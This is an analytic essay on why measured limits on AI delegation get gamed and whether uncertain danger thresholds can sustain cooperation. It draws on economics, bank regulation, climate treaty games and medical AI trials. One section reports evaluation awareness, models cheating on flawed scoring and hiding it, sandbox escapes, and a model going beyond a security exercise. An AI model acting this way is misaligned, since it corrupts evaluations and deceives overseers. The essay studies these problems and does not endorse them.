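When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships in the economy broke down once the authorities tried to use them to guide policy.

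A firm could meet a limit on AI decisions without giving people more control over them. In a hypothetical case, a government wants people to stay in control of business decisions, so it requires that no more than 50% of a firm's decisions go ahead without human sign-off. A lender makes 1,000 decisions a day, and its AI system makes 600 of them, or 60%, alone. The lender then has an employee click "approve" on 200 of those 600, spending four seconds on each and rejecting none. This takes about 13 minutes a day and lowers the lender's figure to 40%, but every applicant gets the same answer as before.

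Sign-off may have been a reasonable indicator before the rule, when firms had no reason to add empty approvals and an approval probably meant that somebody had looked at the case. After the rule, an approval was no longer reliable evidence of this. The rule would also make any threshold estimated from earlier data unreliable. If firms above 50% had once struggled to work without AI, that figure would describe how firms behaved before the rule. This could happen without any dishonesty at the lender, since a manager might sincerely expect the approvals to help and then give the employee too many to read.

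### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical version of Goodhart's law. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms whose house price predictions influence the prices they later have to predict.

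The obvious response is to measure again and correct the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this settles down. Their answer depends on the sensitivity, ε, which is how far outcomes shift for each unit of change in the prediction. It also depends on the penalty for error that the forecaster is trying to minimise. A high γ means that this penalty curves steeply, so one forecast is clearly better than its neighbours. β caps how fast the slope of the penalty can change as the forecast or the data change. Repeated correction is certain to settle on a single stable forecast if

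ε < γ/β

Once ε reaches γ/β, correction never settles in some cases. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means the outcome must move by less than the forecast did.

Suppose that an agency publishes an annual forecast of the percentage of business decisions that AI will make without human review. A high forecast alarms customers, so firms add reviewers, and a low one lets them relax. In this invented case,

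outcome = 50 − s × (forecast − 50)

where s is the sensitivity. Each year the agency uses the last outcome as its new forecast.

| Year | Forecast if s = 0.5 | Forecast if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 70.7 |

If s is 0.5, the forecast's distance from 50 halves every year. If s is 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth every year, and better data would not help because the agency already measures each outcome perfectly.

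A sharp cut-off in the response is worse still. Perdomo and colleagues describe a toy case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. If each new forecast is set to match the last outcome, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. A regulator could create this pattern by imposing strict controls whenever the forecast passed 50% and lifting them whenever it fell below. A fee that rose gradually with the share of unreviewed decisions would be less likely to cause it.

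Even a stable forecast may be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable forecast can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one, because repeated correction does not account for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Forecasts of human influence have a further problem, since the forecast and the outcome could both be 40% every year while all the new approvals were empty.

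The mathematics also suggests that a regulator can reduce distortion by making figures more costly to fake. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who can alter a recorded detail from x to x′ at a cost of (x′ − x)²/(2ε). If the bank's model gives that detail a weight of θ when estimating the risk of default, the applicant does best by lowering the recorded value by εθ. Doubling the cost of alteration halves ε, which halves the distortion.

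However, the framework assumes that the same prediction always produces the same response. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it also assumes that the response changes smoothly, while other models start from the goals of the people involved. A firm that discovers a new way to satisfy a rule may change its figures suddenly, and a new AI model may respond differently from the last one, so a sensitivity that researchers estimated in 2026 might be wrong a year later.

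### AI systems that recognise tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

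One sign of this is that models often consider whether they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

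A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not measure distortion in the results. Anthropic's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, comes closer to measuring this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

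In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The direction matters a great deal. A model will look safer than it is if suspecting a test makes it more careful, but more dangerous than it is if it takes a risk because it thinks the scenario is fake.

There is limited direct evidence on the direction in which AI systems respond. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. One of them, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt also stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same statement to the prompt barely affected the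 earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the rest of the post supports the same conclusion. Across a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, which at first looked like progress. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a more ordinary task with a flaw in its scoring, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, its lower rate of cheating has more to do with the traps than with greater honesty.

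AISI's work suggests that neither problem is confined to one company. In a separate study of sabotage, all the models AISI tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. In its research on cheating, every model AISI tested tried to cheat, and models did not reliably admit it afterwards. A high score may therefore come from a flaw in the test, an example of Goodhart's law.

Experts already disagree about how to interpret such results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic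 and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported on tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This twelvefold drop could be entirely due to safer behavior, or partly due to the model getting better at spotting tests.

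All of this research is about misbehaviour rather than human influence. But the planted cases that could reveal rubber-stamping would have the same problem. If the AI system is more careful with cases that look like tests, the audit will make the office look better run than it usually is.

### Companies that revise their own limits

AI companies also choose many of the limits that apply to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards. The company used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

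Critics see this as abandoning a promise when it became inconvenient. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cite the February decision as one of their reasons, and they also accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

Anthropic's reason is serious, and it also explains why a limit that one company sets for itself makes a poor threshold. The pressure to abandon such a limit is greatest when it begins to constrain the company, and a limit dropped at that point cannot serve as a warning. Whether rivals could keep to a shared limit is a question about cooperation.

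Not every revision is suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Researchers also revise their estimates for Greenland, but they do not have a product whose launch depends on the result.

The threshold for automated AI research is an example of this conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. In early November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9×, and possibly as much as 3×. The writer Mowshowitz cites that estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

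With an estimate of 1.9 and an upper end of 3, people can honestly disagree about whether the true figure has passed 2. Greenland's distance from its tipping point is no clearer. But in the AI case, Anthropic makes the estimate itself, decides what counts as "sustained" and bears the consequences if the threshold has been passed.

Outside evaluators help, but they also depend on the company. METR (2026) disclosed that it had assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This made METR more independent than a company evaluating itself, but less independent than a weather station. METR had much more internal information for its November estimate, so the access a company grants can matter as much as the evaluator's skill.

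Sometimes a threshold has no stated number. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 stayed below its higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what result would have exceeded it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Readers could see that the estimate had risen, but they didn't know how many days would exceed the threshold.

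Public law can be equally open-ended. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what evidence would lead the European Union to add an AI system to its list of high-risk uses, or to remove one. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules cannot anticipate everything a complex system might do. Vague standards are harder to game than precise numbers, but a company can more easily read them in its own favor, so they are tolerable if somebody outside the company interprets them.

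### What bank regulators do about gaming

Banks have been adapting to measurement for much longer than AI companies. In a stress test, a regulator imagines a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses and checks whether the bank has enough capital to absorb them. Every bank has a strong reason to look healthy, and regulators assume this when they design the tests.

One defence is to use several indicators that are hard to satisfy with the same trick. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital. Regulators let it count safer assets at less than full value when it calculates its capital ratio. If its assets count at half their value on average, the ratio is 4 divided by 50, or 8%. If the bank then uses its own risk models to cut the average to a quarter, the ratio doubles to 16% without any new capital. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added a leverage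 ratio that ignores these adjustments, so this bank's leverage ratio would be 4% in both cases.

A regulator could do the same with the invented lender, recording the share of decisions with human sign-off, how long staff spend on each case, and how many planted errors they catch. Approving cases without reviewing them improves only the sign-off figure. The other two measures are harder to fake because longer reviews cost wages and catching errors takes skill. The regulator should not average the results, though, because the firm could then make up for a bad score on a measure that is hard to fake with a good score on one that is easy to fake.

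Companies can also respond to the timing of a measurement. Some European banks used to report their leverage on the last day of the quarter. They cut back short-term lending just before that day and resumed it afterwards. American and British regulators moved to averages over the quarter, so no single day is worth preparing for. Unannounced audits would do something similar for AI, since an office could not bring in extra reviewers just before an audit.

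Surprise is less effective against an AI system, which may recognise a test from its content. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars similarly detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to audit decisions that the system and its human overseers have already made in normal work, where there is no staged scenario to recognise.

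Such audits would still miss dangerous situations that rarely arise, so evaluators will continue to need artificial tests. They will also need tools that the tested models have not worked on. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief, notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems that evaluated them. It recommends that developers preserve the ability to read models' reasoning, which provides much of the evidence about deliberate underperformance.

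Trial periods without the AI look like the hardest test to fake, because people have to do the work. An office could still prepare for its annual week without AI, as the previous section noted. Retraining staff beforehand would make the office more capable, just as raising real capital before a stress test makes a bank safer. But postponing difficult cases or hiring temporary experts would improve only the test result. A regulator could limit that by choosing the week and the cases itself.

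Drills also have drawbacks. A hospital may be unable to switch off a diagnostic system safely, and a firm would lose a week of productivity. Even a successful drill shows only that people have kept their skills, which are just one source of influence.

These defences work for banks partly because regulators have the legal power to choose the scenarios, demand the data, decide who has passed and stop a weak bank from paying dividends. An AI company that can edit an evaluator's summary has much more power over its evaluator than a bank has over its regulator. Giving AI evaluators similar power would take legislation more than better science.

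Even with those powers, stress tests sometimes give false reassurance. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011, but by October governments had to rescue it. The test measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions had stopped lending to it. Regulators can learn from such failures because banks fail fairly often. They would have no second attempt after a worldwide loss of human influence, so the bank comparison suggests ways to control gaming but not how to find the threshold.

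### What a warning would be worth

Gaming a threshold makes it less reliable as a warning, more so in some cases than in others. It doesn't change what disempowerment means, since people could lose their influence whatever the official figures showed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all offices could still manage without AI. If no office games the drill, 95% of the offices that could manage pass, and so do 10% of those that could not. An office that passes then has about a 90% chance of being able to manage. If gaming raises the pass rate among the incapable offices to 60%, that chance falls to 61%, not much better than the 50% the regulator started with. Failure remains informative, because 89% of the offices that fail despite the gaming cannot manage.

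A government should therefore act on a bad result, but treat a good one as only a weak reason to relax. It should be especially wary of results that improve over time. A temperature reading means the same thing every year, but if firms get better at passing drills, the pass rate could rise even as the ability to do without AI declines.

This makes any figure that a company reports about itself close to useless as a warning. A regulator could still use these figures if it checked them against a small random sample of more expensive audits. If the audits found that the lender's reported 40% was really 60%, and other firms understated their figures in the same proportion, the regulator would have to set the reported limit at about 33% to enforce a true limit of 50%. Firms would respond to the new limit too, so the audits would have to continue for as long as the limit was in force.

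## Can a danger limit bring rivals to cooperate if nobody knows where it lies?

A regulator with good audits can hold the firms in its own country to a limit, but rival states have no regulator above them. Each will keep to a shared limit only if it expects to be better off doing so. Restraint by one state helps all of them, but each would rather leave it to the others, which economists call a free-rider problem.

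In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) asks whether fear of a catastrophe could get countries to cooperate. He assumes a tipping point, where the catastrophe happens if countries together cut their emissions by less than a certain amount. A treaty can then set its danger limit at exactly that point.

### When everyone knows where the threshold is

Suppose that ten states can each supply up to 10 units of restraint, such as cuts in emissions. Supplying a unit takes 1 from the supplier's payoff and adds 0.2 to every state's payoff, including the supplier's. The group therefore gets 2 from each unit, but the supplier gets back only 0.2 of the 1 it gave up. Left to themselves, the states supply nothing, although all would gain if all took part.

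Now suppose everyone knows that total restraint below 50 will cause a disaster in which each state loses 15. The states agree to supply 5 units each. A state that breaks the agreement saves 5 by not supplying its share and gives up 1 in benefits, so it is 4 better off before counting the disaster. But total restraint falls to 45, which triggers the disaster, and the state loses 15. Self-interest is enough to keep it in the agreement, without a court or sanctions.

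The states now have a coordination problem, in which each wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs. But if no other state contributes, one state's 10 units can't reach the 50 needed, so it may as well supply nothing. A treaty lets the states settle on the better outcome together. Barrett describes an earlier experiment in which groups of six had to pay in a total of €120 over ten rounds to avoid a likely loss. Only half the groups succeeded, and he thinks the main reason is almost surely that the players couldn't communicate.

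Fear of the disaster can motivate states to restrain themselves only as much as is needed to avoid it. In the example, a 51st unit would still be worth 2 to the group, but no state would supply it.

### When the threshold could be anywhere

Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Each extra unit of restraint then cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to each state. Together with the usual 0.2, a state gets back 0.35 for supplying a unit that costs it 1. The unit is worth 3.5 to the group, but no state has reason to supply it, so restraint falls to zero and each state loses 15. If every state had supplied its full 10 units, there would have been no disaster and each would have made a net gain of 10.

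How much uncertainty an agreement can survive depends on the stakes. If the disaster costs each state X, a unit costs c and returns b directly, and the possible thresholds are spread evenly over a range of width w, restraint pays for each state when

X/w + b ≥ c, or w ≤ X/(c − b)

Here that gives 15/0.8, or 18.75. An agreement to supply 59 units would hold if scientists could show that the threshold lay between 41 and 59, but an agreement to supply 60 would fail if they could narrow it only to between 40 and 60.

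In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the size of the disaster harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about where the limit lies. If states care only about the average loss, a loss that is equally likely to be 10 or 20 has the same effect as a certain loss of 15.

A large enough disaster could also lead states to cooperate despite uncertainty about the threshold. If each state stood to lose 100, a unit of restraint would return 1.2 to the state that supplied it, and every state would supply all it could without a treaty. But a government acts on the loss it expects, so the size of the disaster may not be enough for AI. Even though Kulveit and colleagues class the loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, a government that saw only a 10% chance of the danger being real would count the 100 as 10, and a unit of restraint would return just 0.3.

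### Laboratory tests

Barrett tested the theory with fellow economist Astrid Dannenberg. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups cooperated well if they knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how much they would lose by crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know where the threshold was.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten to find out how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but if the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. A group had only 100 cheap chips, so it also needed expensive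 ones to reach the threshold. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

With these payoffs, cooperation should survive only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Each version of the game had ten groups:

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
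|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between ranges 10 and 20 chips wide. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the danger. Ten players can't divide 155 chips evenly, which may have made it harder to reach the top of the range.

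Groups contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, report that groups contributed an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 with a threshold of exactly 150. The uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half, but the average group still fell short of the lowest possible threshold.

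Players in these one-shot games made only one real contribution, whereas states can watch one another for years. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had groups of six play over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group paid in too little. When the threshold was known to be $120, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, they had a 42% chance. The effect of uncertainty was weaker than in the one-shot games but still large.

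Some groups received better information halfway through. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 did not help, but narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the average chance to 61%, although with so few groups this could have been luck. Even then, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that another $2 from each player would have removed the risk, but only 20% of groups paid enough.

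Real climate thresholds may well be too uncertain to bring governments to cooperate. The estimated range for Greenland's threshold, 0.8 to 3.4 °C, extends about 62% either side of its midpoint. In these experiments, the widest range in which any group made itself safe extended only 10% either side. However, students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, and no experiment can show how precisely negotiators need to know a real threshold.

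### What changes with AI

Because human influence has no agreed unit, a government can't work out how much its own restraint would reduce the risk. In the example, that figure was 0.15 per unit. Without such a figure, the government can only weigh a definite loss from restraint against a general worry.

The point of no return could also move in response to what states do. Training staff to run public services without AI would push it further away, and dismissing those staff would bring it closer. A government could then claim that its preparations entitled it to delegate more to AI, and its rivals would struggle to check that claim. Climate thresholds can also move, but a country can't shift the threshold for Greenland's ice sheet through this kind of domestic preparation.

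In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

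In their model, safety advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which the firms can develop AI. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and in between either outcome can last. Starting level with safety, the firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

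effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable to the firms as it actually is, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both firms advance at full speed. Suppose g is 0.5 and profits would grow by 10% a year. Pacing is then better for the firms only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least about 5% a year. Each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead.

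Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which real firms can't know. But their model shows that rivals can hold back without a sudden jump in danger if they fear the danger enough.

The model works because disaster ends the firms' profits, but a gradual loss of human influence might not end them. An AI-run company could keep earning money for its owners, or for itself, long after most people had lost any say over it. If the leading firm expects no loss of profit, it counts the hazard as zero and races.

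The same problem affects states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries have good reason to avoid a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It gives each country a payoff of 5 if both hold back. If only one races, that country gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because it is dangerous even for the winner, so each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But if the 3 were a 6, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. A payoff of 3 may be about right if control would be lost suddenly. If it would be lost gradually, the leading country could have decades of faster growth and more military power, and its government might reasonably put the payoff at 6.

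Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model two states that can pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. But in some cases the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Although doubt about where a threshold lies undermines restraint, they find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can encourage it. If neither state is sure that it is possible, racing offers a less certain prize, so pausing becomes attractive in more cases.

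A leader that refuses to cooperate may do more damage in AI than in climate policy. In the example with a known threshold of 50, nine states could make up for a tenth that contributed nothing by supplying about 5.6 units each, because their contributions add up. Fudenberg and Koh measure danger by the capability of whichever firm is ahead, so a slower rival can't make up for a fast leader. Gradual disempowerment probably falls between these two cases. Countries that keep people in charge preserve some human influence in the world, but they can't restore it inside a country that doesn't.

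### Could an agreed number be enough?

One reply is that a limit can bring rivals to cooperate without marking a tipping point. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) defends the 2 °C limit as a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Drivers keep to the left in Britain and to the right in France for the same reason, although neither side is naturally safer.

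Governments agreed to a 2 °C limit on warming although nobody had shown that there was a climate tipping point there. The economist William Nordhaus suggested the figure in the 1970s because another 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He called his method "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion. An international advisory group revived the figure in 1990, the European Union adopted it in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 made it prominent worldwide.

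Keeping to the agreement is harder. A driver who switches to the wrong side of the road is likely to crash, whereas a country that emits more than its share saves money. Suppose the states in the example don't know where the threshold is and adopt 50 units as a convention. Each unit costs a state 1 and returns 0.35 to it, so a state gains 3.25 by withholding its 5 units. The laboratory games tested something similar by letting players agree on a target before contributing. With a threshold between 100 and 200, they proposed an average target of 166 but contributed 77.

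A penalty of 5 for any state that misses its share changes the result, because breaking the agreement then leaves a state worse off. This is true even for a state that thinks the disaster is a myth, since it would save only 4 by missing its share. Nobody has to know where the threshold is, as long as everyone can see who has broken the rule. How safe the states are still depends on the number they choose. At 50 units they would face an even chance of disaster, which is much better than the near certainty they started with but still not safe.

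The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, uses a penalty of this kind. Its members restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, and Barrett credits this with turning a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Restricting access to AI chips could play a similar role. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies of essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

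The leader in AI may be the hardest country to punish. If it makes the best chips or models, the other members of an agreement would hurt themselves by cutting it off. Countries that are behind may also object if the limit locks in the leader's advantage. Hatz cites research on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

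The agreed number also has to describe something that governments control. *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) criticizes the 2 °C limit and argues that goals should use indicators based on what "real firms and governments can actually deliver". A government can't promise to keep human influence above 60%, but it could promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing power, or to keep its courts and tax offices able to work for a week without AI.

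### Few developers, many users

An agreement on developing advanced AI would need fewer members than a climate treaty. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, notes that a few nations, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing resources, whereas India, Russia and Brazil all matter for emissions. Cooperation is easier in a small group even without a threshold. In the standard model that Barrett starts from, three countries that cooperate fully each get a payoff of 4.5. If one leaves, the other two cut back their efforts, so the country that left still gets 4.5 and gains nothing. With four countries, one that leaves gets 9.5 instead of 8.

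Monitoring can strengthen an agreement among a few parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies agreements that countries could verify through technology built into AI chips. Under its assumptions, breaking the agreement would look rational only to a country with odds of about 3 to 1 of winning the race. Quick detection makes those odds harder to get, because rivals can respond before the cheat builds a large lead. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for longer. But having few parties doesn't guarantee cooperation. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, even though it was far weaker than a binding limit.

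Delegation involves many more people, because every ministry, bank and newspaper decides how much of its work to hand to AI and keeps the savings. If frontier development paused, they could still delegate to the models they already have. Fear of a distant point of no return is unlikely to stop them, and trade sanctions are poorly suited to changing how a foreign tax office handles its files. States could agree on minimum levels of human capacity and let inspectors check them, but each country would have to enforce them mostly through its own laws. A government that expected to gain from delegation would have little reason to pass such laws.

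## Can the harm be separated from the benefit?

If a local power station switches from coal to wind, a family that heats its home with electricity still has warm rooms, and most of the emissions stop. Separability is the degree to which people can keep a benefit while removing its harm. It is high for electricity and lower for steel, cement and long flights, where fossil fuels are harder to replace.

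The claim that AI's benefits and harms arrive together conflates three questions: when each arrives, who receives each, and whether people can have one without the other. With fossil fuels, the benefit is immediate and the warming builds up over decades. Whoever burns the fuel gets the benefit, while most of the harm falls on other people, many of them not yet born. Changing the energy source removes much of the harm.

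Like burning fossil fuels, delegating decisions to AI brings immediate benefits and may cause harm later, but more of that harm falls on the people who delegate and on their colleagues. The harm may also be much harder to separate from the benefit. If a ministry lets an AI system decide who receives disability payments, it saves work because officials no longer make those decisions, which is also how they lose influence. There is no by-product to filter out. If officials made the decisions and the AI only wrote the letters, the ministry would save less time but give up very little influence.

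Medicine is a good place to test this, because researchers have measured how doctors perform both with AI and without it.

### Finding more cancers with less work

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Half had standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and estimated the risk in each mammogram, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

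*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI screening came with a 44% lower reading workload. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. It narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how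 often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

The women benefited almost immediately. So did the hospitals, since breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Any loss of the radiologists' own skill is harder to see, because none of these results measures how well they would read mammograms alone after years of working with AI. But radiologists who read fewer mammograms also get less practice. One who used to do 10,000 readings a year would do 5,600, unless the hospital used the spare time to screen more women.

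### When doctors work without the AI again

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after it has been introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot growths, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with procedures done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

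Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani adds that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more. He also doubts that anyone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

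Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This is how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
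|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, which was the only clear change. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Unaided skill may therefore dip while doctors use AI and recover afterwards, which would mean little hysteresis.

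The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may have relied on it very little. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

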